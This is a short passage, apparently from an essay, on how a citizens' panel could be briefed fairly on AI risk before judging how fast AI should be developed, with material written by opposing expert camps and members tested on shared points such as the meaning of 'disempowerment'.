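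How fast to develop AI is a suitable question for a panel, because the answer depends partly on how much risk people will accept. But the members would need to know what the risk might be, and whoever briefs them could influence the result. Frazier would leave the training material to experts in government and industry, some of whom might benefit if members took the danger less seriously. Soares and his allies would have the opposite bias. Organisers could instead ask people from Hinton's side and LeCun's side to write half the material each and correct one another's factual errors. They could then test the members on points that both sides accept, such as what "disempowerment" means and which steps in the argument remain in dispute. Passing the test would show that a member understood what she was estimating, though her estimate could still be wrong.
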